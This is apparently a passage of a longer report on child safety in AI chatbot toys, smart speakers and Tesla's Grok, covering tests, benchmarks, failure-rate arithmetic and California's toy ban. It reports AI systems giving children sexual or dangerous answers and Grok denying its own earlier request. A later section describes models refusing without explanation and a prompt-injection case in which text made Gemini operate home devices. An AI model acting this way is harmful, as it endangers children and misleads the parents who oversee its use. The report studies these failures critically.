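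The UK campaign group Alliance 4 Children tested a Luocute plush bunny by having an adult speak to it as a young child would. According to the group, the bunny gave sexual answers, including one that treated a young child as able to consent to sexual touching. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reports that the group made a video about the toy and that campaigners found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

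The group's testers were adults playing children, which addresses one objection to the Kumma tests, that a model might have treated the tester as an adult. But the testers still chose where to lead the conversation, and a real child might never have led it there.

Ebloma's stuffed yeti, ILY, directed users to batteries and plastic bags, according to *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026).

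### Why Kumma improved and Alilo's bunny did not

Both toys gave explicit answers in PIRG's 2025 tests, and both companies responded publicly. A year later the results were very different.

| | FoloToy's Kumma | Alilo's bunny |
|---|---|---|
| Sales after the 2025 tests | Suspended, then resumed within two weeks | No suspension reported |
| OpenAI's response | Cut off FoloToy's access | Said it had no direct relationship with Alilo |
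| What the company said it was doing | Strengthening moderation and adding safety rules | A "rigorous and detailed review and verification process" |
| Long conversations in the 2026 tests | Cut off inappropriate topics | Gave sexually explicit answers |

Alilo described its review to NBC News in December 2025 but does not appear to have published what the review found or what the company changed. PIRG wrote in 2026 that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient", but the bunny's software may not have changed between 2025 and 2026. Alternatively, Alilo may have made a change that worked in short conversations and failed in long ones.

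FoloToy was under more pressure because, without OpenAI's model, it had to change something to keep selling a working bear. By December 2025, PIRG found that Kumma no longer gave its worst answers, as Harding reported, and the improvement was still there 11 months later. FoloToy told PIRG that it had built its own moderation system instead of using OpenAI's tools for detecting harmful content. That system was presumably too weak in the original bear, but FoloToy could tighten it whichever model the bear used.

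Alilo's result was avoidable. FoloToy, also a small company, had fixed a very similar fault in a similarly priced toy within weeks. This doesn't establish that FoloToy cared more about safety, because the two companies may have used different models by 2026, and a newer model could account for some of Kumma's improvement.

### What a few conversations can show

People ran these tests by hand, on a few toys at a time. Like PIRG's first tests of Kumma, they show that a toy can give a certain answer, but not how often it does. Neither Daily Voice nor Tangermann reports how many conversations testers had with each toy, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from their figures.

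Repeated failures give some evidence of how often a toy fails. If PIRG held ten long conversations with Alilo's bunny each year, and each had a 1% chance of turning explicit, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. The chance of a failure in both years would be about 0.9%. PIRG saw failures in both years, so the true rate under this kind of questioning was probably well above 1%. The rate could be far lower in ordinary play, because the researchers were looking for failures.

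Passing a content test is weaker evidence than failing one. If a toy gives an explicit answer in one long conversation out of 50, a tester who holds ten such conversations has an 82% chance of seeing no explicit answers (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). Kumma behaved well in 2026 but could still have a fault that a family might eventually encounter, though it would have to be much rarer than the one PIRG found in 2025.

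The results also can't be used to estimate what share of AI toys are unsafe. Two of the seven toys PIRG tested gave sexually explicit answers. Even if PIRG had picked the seven at random, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all AI toys that give such answers would run from about 4% to 71%. The sample was not random, since at least three of the toys had been in PIRG's 2025 tests. PIRG also advises parents against buying AI toys at all, and campaigners have reason to publicize the worst answers they get, so the quoted answers, though real, may not be typical.

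Common Sense Media judged 27% of the answers inappropriate. These included content on self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe role-play. A different list of questions could have produced a rate of 5% or 50%. Answers from the same conversation also tend to resemble one another because the software sends earlier replies back to the model, so ten bad answers in one conversation are weaker evidence than one bad answer in each of ten conversations.

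A better estimate would need many fresh conversations with each toy, using the same script for every toy, based on things children really say. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 trials without a failure. If each trial were a 20-minute conversation, testing by hand would take 100 hours per toy, or 700 hours for seven toys. A toy maker could test much faster by having a program send text directly to its own server and run hundreds of conversations at once. Alilo, GoLabs and Contixo do not appear to have published any such test.

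## Chatbots in smart speakers and cars

Children also talk to smart speakers and cars, which companies sell mainly to adults. In December 2021, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested a dangerous challenge to a ten-year-old girl. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a US government case over recordings of children that it had kept. In 2025, a Canadian journalist said that Grok, the chatbot in the family's Tesla, had asked a child for nude pictures. Grok could only talk at the time, but it can now operate parts of the car.

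### A challenge from the web

Kristin Livdahl and her daughter had been doing challenges from a gym teacher on YouTube when the girl asked Alexa for another one through the family's Echo speaker. Alexa searched the web and read out a challenge involving a coin and a live electrical plug, which can cause shocks and fires. Livdahl shouted "No Alexa, no!", CTV News reported. Her daughter said she was too smart to try it.

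Livdahl posted a screenshot of Alexa's activity record, and Amazon acknowledged an "error". In the screenshot, quoted in a CNN report carried by East Idaho News, Alexa introduced the challenge as "something I found on the web" and named the site. The site was apparently warning people about the challenge, according to the Canadian outlet Narcity, but Alexa read out the description without the warning.

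No language model wrote this reply. Unlike Hello Barbie, which had a fixed script, Alexa could read aloud from websites that nobody at Amazon had checked. NBC DFW reported that the challenge had been on TikTok and other platforms for about a year. Amazon could therefore have blocked it in advance. A language model given the whole page would probably be more likely to keep the warning, but it can also generate dangerous advice without a source page, as the AI toys did.

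Livdahl posted the screenshot on a Sunday, and by Tuesday Amazon said it had fixed the error. Amazon did not tell CTV News what it had changed. Stopping Alexa from reading out other dangerous pages would have been much harder than blocking one answer, which is quick.

### Children's recordings

The FTC's case against Amazon was about data that Amazon itself had collected and kept, not a break-in or an unsuitable answer. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, according to EPIC (2023). The agency alleged that Amazon kept their voice recordings and locations indefinitely, even when a profile was no longer in use, and failed to honor parents' requests to delete data. The consumer groups Center for Digital Democracy, Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America had asked the FTC in 2019 to investigate.

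The FTC alleged violations of COPPA and the FTC Act, as it had in the VTech case. Amazon agreed to the $25 million penalty on May 31, 2023, and separately to $5.8 million in refunds over its Ring doorbell cameras, the Associated Press (2023) reported. The Alexa settlement also included a permanent injunction, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*.

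According to the FTC, the settlement requires Amazon to delete children's inactive Alexa accounts, tell users about the lawsuit and run a privacy program for location data. It also bars Amazon from using location data, voice recordings or children's information to create or improve a product once a customer has asked for them to be deleted. This ban would presumably cover training a language model.

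Amazon denied breaking the law and said it had kept the recordings to improve Alexa's speech recognition, ZDNET reported. Better recognition is useful because a device that mishears a child can give a bad answer, as happened in the BBC's test of My Baby Bunny. But it doesn't justify keeping a recording after a parent has asked Amazon to delete it.

The penalty was about $31 for each child's profile, compared with about a dollar for each child's Kid Connect account in the VTech case. It was still small for Amazon, whose 2022 sales of about $514 billion averaged more than the full penalty every half hour.

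### Grok in a Canadian Tesla

Grok is made by xAI, a company founded by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, and is unrelated to Curio's toy rocket of the same name. Tesla began adding the chatbot to cars in July 2025, and some Canadian cars received it automatically that October.

Farah Nasser, who has worked for the broadcasters Global News and CBC, was driving with her 12-year-old son, her daughter and her daughter's friend, both 10. The children asked Grok whether Cristiano Ronaldo or Lionel Messi was the better soccer player. Nasser said that within minutes, Grok told one of them to send nude pictures.

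Nasser could not film while driving. Daily Hive reports that after parking, she sent the children indoors and recorded herself questioning Grok. She asked what it had told her to send, and Grok answered that it was probably a nude, then gave a sexual reason. When she said it had been talking to a ten-year-old, it denied making the request. It later joked that the request might have been a typo.

| | What is known | Evidence |
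|---|---|---|
| First conversation | Grok asked a child for nude pictures | Nasser's account, which CBC could not verify |
| Second conversation | Grok made sexual remarks to Nasser | Nasser's video |
| "Not safe for work" setting | Off | Nasser's account |
| Kids mode | Off | Nasser's account |
| Personality | "Gork", described as a lazy male, which her son had chosen | Nasser's account |
| Tesla's answer | None | CBC's request for comment |
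| xAI's answer | "Legacy media lies" | Replies to CBC and Daily Hive |

MobileSyrup's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI reportedly asked Toronto boy to send nudes* (2025) is the source for the details of the settings and CBC's attempt to verify the story. It says Grok made the request to the 12-year-old, but Nasser refers to a ten-year-old in the video. All three children were in the car, so it is unclear which one Grok was answering.

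Grok's apparent admission is weak evidence about the first conversation, because a language model generates plausible text, and one playing a crude, joking character might produce "a nude" whether or not the first conversation included that request. But Nasser had not used the word before Grok did, and the software may still have been sending the model the earlier conversation. The video is better evidence of a different problem, because it shows Grok making sexual remarks when, according to Nasser, the car's adult setting was off.

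xAI's reply did not address what Nasser had said. The company sent the same words to Fortune (2026) a few months later in response to questions about sexualized images that Grok had generated. CBC thought the reply it received was automated. Neither Tesla nor xAI appears to have explained what happened in Nasser's car.

### Who is speaking?

A toy maker can assume that a child will use its product, but the software in a car or smart speaker has to identify who is talking or rely on someone to choose the right setting first.

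Drivers can use Grok as guests, without an account, according to Tesla's help page *Grok*. xAI processes the conversations, which remain anonymous to Tesla. This protects the family's privacy, but Grok may then have no information about the driver's age, let alone the passengers' ages. The anonymity would also make a complaint like Nasser's harder for Tesla to check. xAI's policy describes Grok as "not directed" to children under 13, but a guest mode does little to keep them out.

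Tesla offers two modes for children, Story Time and Trivia Game. It also lists five modes for adults: Unhinged, Sexy, Motivation, Romantic and Argumentative (The Independent's *Grok AI gets a ‘sexy’ personality for UK Tesla owners*). Tesla has not explained how it moderates the adult modes while someone is driving, according to the Australian motoring site WhichCar. Nasser had not turned on the children's setting or the adult one. With both off, many parents would expect an ordinary assistant that did not talk about sex.

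Tesla added parental controls in May 2026, seven months after Nasser's report. Tessie's *Version 2026.20* (2026), a copy of the release notes, describes how to block the car's web browser, video apps and games. In July, Tesla added a lock that stops rear passengers from changing what is on the rear screen. The notes on these two controls do not mention Grok, so a parent who used both might still leave the chatbot available.

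The concerns extend beyond the adult modes. Education Week (2026) quotes answers from the Grok chatbot, tested outside the car. It advised one user to fake an illness to get out of school and told another, who had complained about strict parents, to move out. A teenager could probably tell that these answers were jokes, but a younger child might not, and a filter for sexual content would not block them.

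Smart speakers have the same difficulty with age. Amazon has moved Alexa to language models with Alexa+, and Google is replacing its older speaker assistant with Gemini for Home. In September 2026, a mother of three in the US said on TikTok that she was getting rid of her Echo Show, an Amazon speaker with a screen. When her son, who was almost five, was asking about Pokémon, Alexa had allegedly asked for his name and age and whether he had siblings (Ghosh (2026), in *Woman Says Her Kid Was Asking Alexa Questions About Pokemon*).

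This is one parent's account, and it is unclear whether the speaker was running Alexa+. But the behavior is plausible, since PIRG found that AI toys also ask follow-up questions. Asking a child's age could be useful if the software then switched to a children's mode. It also matters under COPPA, because an answer of "four" makes it harder for the company to say it did not know the user was a child.

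### When the assistant can operate things

When Grok arrived in Tesla's cars in July 2025, it could not control the windows or air conditioning, according to Fortune (2025). By February 2026 it could set destinations, and in the spring it gained a wake phrase, "Hey Grok". An update in July 2026 let it make phone calls, adjust the cabin temperature and open the glovebox (Electrek's *Tesla’s 2026 Summer Update*).

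Other carmakers had done this earlier. Some Chinese cars have assistants that can open the windows, and BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have been introducing assistants that handle general questions and commands to the car, according to TechRadar's *Tesla just fixed one of my biggest problems with in-car Grok* (2026).

In the usual design, the company gives the model a list of functions, such as setting a temperature, and the model can reply with a request to use one. Ordinary software, not the model, carries out the request and can check it against fixed rules first.

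A mistaken action takes effect at once, whereas bad advice harms a child only if someone follows it, which Livdahl's daughter did not. An assistant that misheard a child could switch on a heater in an empty room or unlock the front door without anyone noticing. Opening a car's glovebox could also be dangerous, because some drivers keep medicine or a gun in it.

However, actions are easier to restrict than words because the list of functions is finite, like Hello Barbie's script. A company can leave door locks off the list, limit how long a heater runs, or require a parent to confirm a request on a phone. Like filters, these limits work whatever the model generates. But they make the assistant less convenient, which gives companies a reason to use fewer of them.

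An assistant that can operate devices also creates a new kind of security failure. In August 2025, WIRED reported that researchers had publicly shown that when a user asked Google's Gemini assistant to read a text, the text could make it operate devices in the home. Google said that it had introduced fixes and that no malicious hackers had used the method. The weakness was in how the model handled text, rather than in a login page or a database as in the Bondu and CloudPets cases, so a better password would not have prevented the attack.

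This matters more as assistants gain access to private accounts. In September 2026, Tesla announced that Grok could connect to a driver's email, calendar and files (Bailey, 2026, *Grok in your Tesla just got connected to your inbox*). The assistant can therefore read messages from strangers while also having partial control of the car. A more everyday risk is that a passenger could ask it about the owner's email, unless the software checks who is speaking.

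### Large companies and small toy makers

Amazon and Tesla have far more money and staff than companies like FoloToy, but they have not always responded better.

| | Amazon's Alexa | Grok in Tesla cars | Small toy makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a reported fault | Fix announced within two days in 2021 | No fix announced for Nasser's report | Bondu took about a day and FoloToy 11 days; Alilo's bunny still failed after 11 months |
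| Age settings | Separate profiles for children | Two children's modes and five adult modes | Ages on Miko 3 and Curio's rocket; none on Kumma in PIRG's 2025 tests |
| Source of the language model | Amazon and Anthropic, for Alexa+ | xAI | Usually an outside developer, such as OpenAI |

Size does not explain the differences in speed, since each of these companies can change its product remotely. Tesla's updates may take a few weeks to reach every car, according to Electrek, but Grok runs on xAI's servers, so xAI could change its answers without updating the cars.

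Remote updates can also add a chatbot to a product a family already owns. Parents who distrust AI toys can choose not to buy them, but Grok appeared in Canadian Teslas that people had bought without it. The Independent reports that Volvo is adding Gemini to thousands of older cars.

Large companies have more control over the model than toy makers that rent one, so its faults should be easier to fix. Renting has one safety advantage, because the supplier can cut off access, as OpenAI did with FoloToy. Tesla is unlikely to face the same pressure from xAI, since Musk has led both companies and promotes Grok as an edgier alternative to chatbots with more safeguards.

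Shops have less influence over large companies too. By early December 2026, Amazon had removed toys made by at least eight companies, including Miko, Curio and Alilo, according to a Fairplay list that Giella reports. Tesla sells its cars directly, so no retailer can remove them, and Amazon's own store is a main outlet for the Echo. Regulators can still act against either company, but the Alexa penalty came four years after consumer groups first complained.

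## How far a model's safety training holds in a toy

Most AI toys use a language model that already has safety training, which works fairly well on single questions. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave safe replies to about 94.5% of harmful prompts adapted to children and teenagers. But GPT-4o was also Kumma's default model when the bear discussed sex in detail with PIRG's testers.

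The difference has three likely explanations. The model's safety training may become less effective as a conversation goes on. The model developer may have designed that training for adults without considering five-year-olds. Or the toy maker may have added weak instructions and filters.

### How to tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | What testers would see | A test that would support it |
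|---|---|---|
| The training weakens in use | Suitable answers at first, unsuitable ones later | Ask the same question at the start and again after an hour of harmless talk |
| The training is for adults | Answers that would suit an adult, even at the start | State the child's age and see whether the answer improves |
| The toy maker's guardrails are weak | Different behavior from two toys with the same model | Keep the model and change only the system prompt or the filter |

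All three can be true of one toy. Every content failure also involves the toy maker's guardrails, because a good enough filter would have blocked the answer, whatever produced it. Blaming the guardrails is therefore informative only if ordinary care by the toy maker would have prevented the failure.

Outsiders can rarely run these tests on a toy because they usually can't choose its model or read its system prompt. The next best evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with rules for scoring the answers. Researchers usually put these questions directly to the model rather than through a toy.

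### Training designed for adults

OpenAI has partly confirmed this explanation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it acknowledges that it historically "specified a single ideal model behavior for all of our users". It later added protections for users it knows are under 18. R.J. Cross of PIRG told Daily Voice that the models in AI toys "are designed for adult users, not children".

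Safe-Child-LLM, the early benchmark on which GPT-4o did well, has 200 prompts, half for ages 7 to 12 and half for ages 13 to 17. Human reviewers marked each reply as safe or harmful and graded it from 0, a firm refusal with an explanation, to 5, a reply that encourages the harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with about 95% safe replies, just ahead of GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3 scored between 85% and 90%, and two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, scored 74.2% and 71.5%.

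These scores are of little use for predicting the worst toy failures. Jiao and colleagues left explicit sexual content, drug use and detailed self-harm out of the younger children's set because they thought such questions unrealistic at that age. More than a third of that set is about illegal activities instead. A model could therefore score 100% on it and still talk about sex the way Kumma did. The benchmark also uses separate prompts, so it does not test what happens after half an hour of conversation.

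KIDBench, a benchmark for ages 7 to 11 released in May 2026, measures more than refusals. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, 2026) collected situations that parents, teachers and childcare workers had described online and rewrote them as 500 questions, 50 in each of ten categories. The categories include sexual content, self-harm, physical health, bullying, online safety, school conduct and harmless questions for comparison.

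They put each question to the models in three ways:

- with no sign that a child was asking, as in "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?"
- with a hint, such as a mention of a school friend's drawing
- with no hint in the question, but with a system prompt stating that the user was a child aged 7 to 11.

The 13 models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3.6-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5-Mini, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored the answers from 1 to 5 on how safe the content was, whether a child of that age could follow it, how supportive it was, what moral guidance it gave, and whether it set limits and sent the child to a suitable adult.

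When nothing suggested that the user was a child, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. A hint that the user was a child raised scores by 8.6% to 46.8%, depending on the model, and stating the child's age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. With the age stated, every model scored above 3.8, and Qwen-3.6-27B scored highest at 4.98.

Answers that scored low on KIDBench usually weren't dangerous. When nothing indicated that the user was a child, the judge found that 88% of answers were wrong for the child's stage of development and about 80% lacked adequate safeguards, but only 13.5% encouraged or enabled something harmful. A hint that the user was a child reduced the share of harmful answers only slightly, to 10.2%, while factual errors rose from 3.4% to 7.6%, perhaps because simpler explanations leave more out. Such a hint therefore seems to improve a model's tone and level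 more than it prevents harmful answers.

KORA, a project that tests AI products for child safety, got a similar result with a different benchmark. Herlin, in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, reports that models failed nearly half of the scenarios on average, and that all 32 improved when told the child's age, by an average of 26 points. Newer models were not always safer, so a toy maker cannot assume that switching to the latest model will make its toy safer. OpenAI's scores rose by nearly 40 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, then fell with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Instant.

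Contixo's plush cat, which described massacres, fits this explanation best of all the toys. Some of what Alilo's bunny said about sex also fits, because it stressed consent. Kumma fits less well because it brought up sexual role-play unprompted, which few developers would want even from a general assistant.

Miko 3 helped testers find matches even though its age setting was 5. Either the setting never reached the model in a useful form, or telling the model the child's age was not enough to stop it from helping. The published tests cannot show which.

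### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the conversation gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its training was supposed to prevent.

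OpenAI has since reported progress twice. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that the company's latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It does not give the starting rates, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI still calls the problem "a difficult, long-term challenge".

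These figures are for ChatGPT, and toys may not get the full benefit. Some of the improvement comes from training, which could reach a toy if its maker uses the newer model. But some comes from software around the model, such as the short safety notes ChatGPT can carry over from earlier conversations, and a toy maker would have to build its own version. OpenAI also measured responses about suicide, self-harm and violence toward others, while the toys' worst reported answers in long conversations were about sex.

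Arif and colleagues tested conversations too, though short ones. They had one language model, Gemma-4-31B, play a child and ask five questions in a row, each following up on the previous answer. They ran 100 scenarios, with and without telling the tested model the child's age. If Q1 to Q5 are the scores of the five answers, they defined the peak drop as:

Q1 − min(Q2, Q3, Q4, Q5)

The largest peak drop was 0.959 points on the five-point scale. Part of any peak drop is random variation, because the formula compares the first answer with the worst of four later ones. Arif and colleagues also fitted a trend across all five answers, which does not have this bias, and quality still fell on average. It fell most for Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3-4B and two of the three Llama models, 3.2-3B and 3.3-70B. Larger or newer models such as Gemma-4-31B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude-Haiku-4.5 were more stable. Stating the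 age raised the scores but did not significantly change how fast they fell.

Unexpectedly, the answers became worse mostly because the models refused more often without explanation and offered less emotional support, not because they gave out more harmful information. A toy that replies "I can't help with that" to a worried child's fifth question would pass PIRG's content tests but would not help the child much.

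Kumma, Alilo's bunny and GoLabs' panda showed the opposite trend, giving more unsuitable answers as conversations went on. Five questions may be too few to produce this effect, since a 20-minute conversation could easily contain 50.

Safety training plausibly weakened in these toys, but PIRG's tests do not prove it. The researchers often moved toward mature topics gradually, so the conversation's length and subject changed together. To separate the two effects, a tester could talk with the toy about dinosaurs for 20 minutes and then ask a question it had handled well at the start. If the answer was still suitable, gradual steering would be a more likely cause than length.

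Both causes could work through the conversation history, because one borderline answer becomes part of the text that the model continues. The transcript also grows while the system prompt stays the same length, so after an hour, 300 words of instructions might accompany several thousand words of chat. A toy maker can limit this by sending the model fewer old messages or by repeating the important rules near the end of the text. Sending fewer messages makes the toy more forgetful, as Miko 3 was.

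### Instructions and filters added by the toy maker

In KIDBench, a system prompt that stated the child's age in one 11-word sentence raised scores by an average of 1.667 points over questions with no sign of a child. Any toy maker could add such a sentence, so one that doesn't cannot reasonably put all the blame for poor answers on an adult-centered model.

The system prompt also affects how safely a model responds. *MinorBench* (2025), a benchmark that grew out of a chatbot's use in a middle school, tested six models under different system prompts and found large differences in how well they refused unsuitable questions from children. Herlin reports that the best predictor of a model's safety score was how often it suggested involving a parent, teacher or other trusted adult. This accounted for 77% of the variation between models, although the scoring rules may reward such suggestions.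 How often a model admitted uncertainty accounted for 31%.

A rule to mention an adult is not enough if that advice comes after the answer, as it did when Kumma talked about knives. The rule may also send a child to the person causing the harm. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be harming the child, and about a quarter sent the child to a parent or relative without warning that this person might be responsible.

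PIRG's comparison of toys supports the view that toy makers affect how well guardrails work. In its 2025 report, quoted by FlowingData (2025), PIRG concluded that some companies were adding guardrails for children but that these "vary in effectiveness". Curio's rocket held up better than Kumma, but nobody has established that the two toys used the same model, so the difference may come from the models rather than the toy makers.

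Kumma's improvement would be the best evidence if FoloToy had changed only its own rules, but whether it also changed the model is disputed. FoloToy kept advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but Futurism reported that OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. This undercuts the earlier reading of FoloToy's menu as a sign that OpenAI had lifted the suspension.

A fairer test would examine both the bare model and the finished product. KORA has begun testing finished apps. A language model plays a child aged 10 to 12 or 13 to 17 and talks to each app through its ordinary screen, with the company's own system prompt and filters in place. KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* covers 11 apps and 1,144 conversations, of which 47% failed. Bare models failed at a similar rate in KORA's earlier test, but the two tests used different conversations and models, so the similarity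 could be a coincidence rather than a sign that the apps' guardrails added little.

### Small models and other languages

A model small enough to run inside the toy would keep the conversation at home, so the company would have no transcripts to leave on a server. At present, though, models that small are less safe than larger ones.

Cohere Labs Community's *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* compares four models on conversations with children in 23 languages. An answer passes only if it meets a standard set for that question, such as steering the child away from something dangerous. Gemma 4 31B passed 38.4% of the time, Command A 37.8%, Aya Expanse 32B 33.4% and TinyAya, a model small enough for a phone, 14%. TinyAya sometimes fell out of character, repeated itself in a loop or answered in the wrong language.

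The small model, TinyAya, did better than the three larger models in at least one case. When a child remarks in Czech on what she is wearing, the larger models ask for details of her clothes, which the benchmark counts as a privacy failure. TinyAya passed because it did not ask. No model passed more than 35% of the privacy questions, largely because friendly chatbots tend to ask about whatever the child has just mentioned, as AI toys also do.

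A model's size may be less of an obstacle than its training. Arif and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weaker models they tested, and trained it further on about 22,000 answers suited to children to make KIDLlama. It scored above 4.9 with or without any sign that the user was a child. Three people compared its answers with those of Qwen-3.6-27B, the best of the original 13 models, and each preferred KIDLlama's more often. The AI judge that scored KIDLlama had also helped select the training answers, so the scores are probably inflated, but the human ratings do not have this problem.

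The project used roughly 30 to 40 hours on a high-end graphics processor, not counting the use of other companies' models, which is an amount of computing a small toy maker could afford. That a modest amount of suitable training made a large difference also supports the view that developers' training has neglected children.

Models perform unevenly across languages. On the Cohere community's benchmark, every model did best in English. In Telugu, Thai and Swahili, even the stronger models passed only 10% to 25% of questions, and TinyAya passed almost none. When Arif and colleagues translated their questions, most models scored nearly as well in Mandarin and Hindi as in English, but some smaller ones did much worse in Urdu. Someone who tests a toy only in English could therefore approve one that is far less suitable for a child who speaks Urdu to it.

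### What written tests miss

Stan reported that My Baby Bunny gave the BBC's reporter a crisis message after apparently mishearing her. KIDBench, Safe-Child-LLM and the Cohere community's benchmark would not have caught this, because they all use written prompts and the model would have received the correct word. None of the three explanations covers this case, because the model may have responded sensibly to the wrong words.

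Speech recognition that works well for adult testers may not work well for small children, who mispronounce words, stop halfway through a sentence and talk over the reply. Testers could check for this by playing recordings of children to the toy and comparing its transcript with what the children said.

The simulated children in these benchmarks are also only approximations. Human reviewers judged 70% of the questions from KIDBench's simulated child to be clearly childlike, 26% to have minor problems and 4% not to be childlike. A real child may lose interest, change the subject or ask the same thing repeatedly. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025), which simulated children at several ages, found that the models' weaknesses varied with the child's age. KIDBench starts at age 7, but many AI toys are for children as young as 3.

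The scores also depend on which model judges the answers. The Cohere community used five judges, and GPT-5.4 passed 16% of answers while the others passed 33% to 39%. GPT-5.4 was stricter but ranked the answers in much the same order, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than any single pass rate. Arif and colleagues tried six alternatives to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the KIDBench judge, and all six gave higher average scores. They did not check DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores directly against those of human experts.

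Human experts would not settle every case either, since clinicians who rated ChatGPT's mental health answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### One bad answer in 1,000

Suppose a toy gives an unsuitable answer once in every 1,000, and a child gets 50 answers a day. If each answer is independent of the others, the chance of at least one bad answer in a week is:

1 − 0.999^350 ≈ 0.30

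If a toy gives a child 50 answers a day and one in 1,000 is unsuitable, the child has about a 30% chance of hearing an unsuitable answer in a week and should expect about 18 in a year. To reduce the chance of hearing any in a year to 1%, the toy maker would need a failure rate of about one in 1.8 million. Confirming that rate by testing alone would take more than 5 million answers without a failure.

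The failure rate of one in 1,000 is an invented figure. It is far below the 27% of answers that Common Sense Media rated inappropriate, but the two are compatible. If a toy fails on 27% of sensitive questions and on nothing else, and a child asks one sensitive question in every 270, the toy fails on one question in 1,000 overall. Nobody has published how often small children ask their toys such questions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

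Bad answers are probably not independent, because they tend to come together, as Kumma's did once a long conversation had turned to sex. If they came in runs of ten, the child would still get about 18 bad answers a year, but in only about two conversations. The chance of getting at least one in a given week would fall from 30% to about 3%, but each bad conversation would be much worse.

Failures would also be uneven between children. A child who talks only about dinosaurs may never hear anything unsuitable, but one who keeps asking about something overheard at school would be more likely to. If one child in ten got all the bad answers, that child's rate would be one in 100, even with an average of one in 1,000. The chance of at least one bad answer in a week would be about 97% for that child and zero for the other nine.

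Toys of the same brand can also fail together. They usually share a model and a system prompt, so a faulty update could give thousands of children bad answers on the same day. A toy maker that tests only before launch would not catch such a fault.

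## California's sales ban and Amazon's removal of AI toys, 2026

California bans the sale of toys that contain a companion chatbot, an AI system that can act as a friend, for four years from January 1, 2027. The ban applies regardless of a toy's guardrails. New York has passed a similar five-year ban that starts on February 22, 2027. By December 2, 2026, Amazon was removing most AI toys for children from its store and requiring brands to get approval before selling them.

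### What the California law prohibits

Senator Steve Padilla, a San Diego Democrat, introduced the toy ban as Senate Bill 867 (SB 867) on January 5, 2026. According to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026), the state Senate passed it 39–0 in May, the Assembly passed it 74–1 on August 31, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10. It became law alongside a separate package on social media and AI chatbots, which Austin (2026) reported the same day in *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*.

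The law's scope depends on its definitions of "companion chatbot" and "toy". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies in ordinary language and can meet a user's social needs, including by seeming human and keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It defines a toy as any physical item that a company designs, makes or markets for children under 16 to play with.

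The ban's age limit changed twice. Senator Steve Padilla's first draft, published by the California State Senate (2025), covered toys for children aged 12 or under. By June the limit had risen to under 18, and in August the Assembly lowered it to under 16. A press release from Padilla's office, *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, gives both 16 and 18, but the law uses 16.

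The definition of a companion chatbot comes from SB 243, a law Padilla wrote in 2025, and has three exceptions:

- bots used only for customer service, business tasks, research or technical help
- video game characters that talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex
- stand-alone speakers with a voice assistant that does not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

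An ordinary smart speaker would therefore usually remain legal, and the law would not cover a chatbot in a car because a car is not a toy. The law has no exception for educational toys, so a robot that teaches spelling is illegal to sell if it is also a companion chatbot, although the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics wrote that the bill does not prohibit educational technologies.

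The ban applies to anyone who makes, sells or exchanges such a toy, holds it for sale or offers it to a retailer. Families can keep the toys they have, unlike German owners of the My Friend Cayla doll, and companies can keep running the chatbots inside them. The ban has no exception for used toys, so a parent who resold one after January 1 would apparently break the law.

### Lawsuits and a four-year wait

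Selling a chatbot toy in California leads only to civil liability, whereas selling a toy contaminated with a toxic substance is already a misdemeanor. Someone actually harmed by a violation can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. That minimum is about ten times the price of a Kumma, but a parent whose child's toy had behaved well might struggle to show any harm.

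The state's justice department also expects to investigate violations. It estimated it would need up to $850,000 a year for a lawyer, an investigator and two other employees, according to a legislative analysis in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). The department said it could not absorb the cost, and the act provides no money. How actively the state enforces the ban will depend on later budgets.

The California Retailers Association asked that shops be liable only if they "knowingly" sold a banned toy, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026). Lawmakers did not add that condition, so a shop could be liable even if a distributor had not mentioned the chatbot. This gives shops a reason to check toys themselves.

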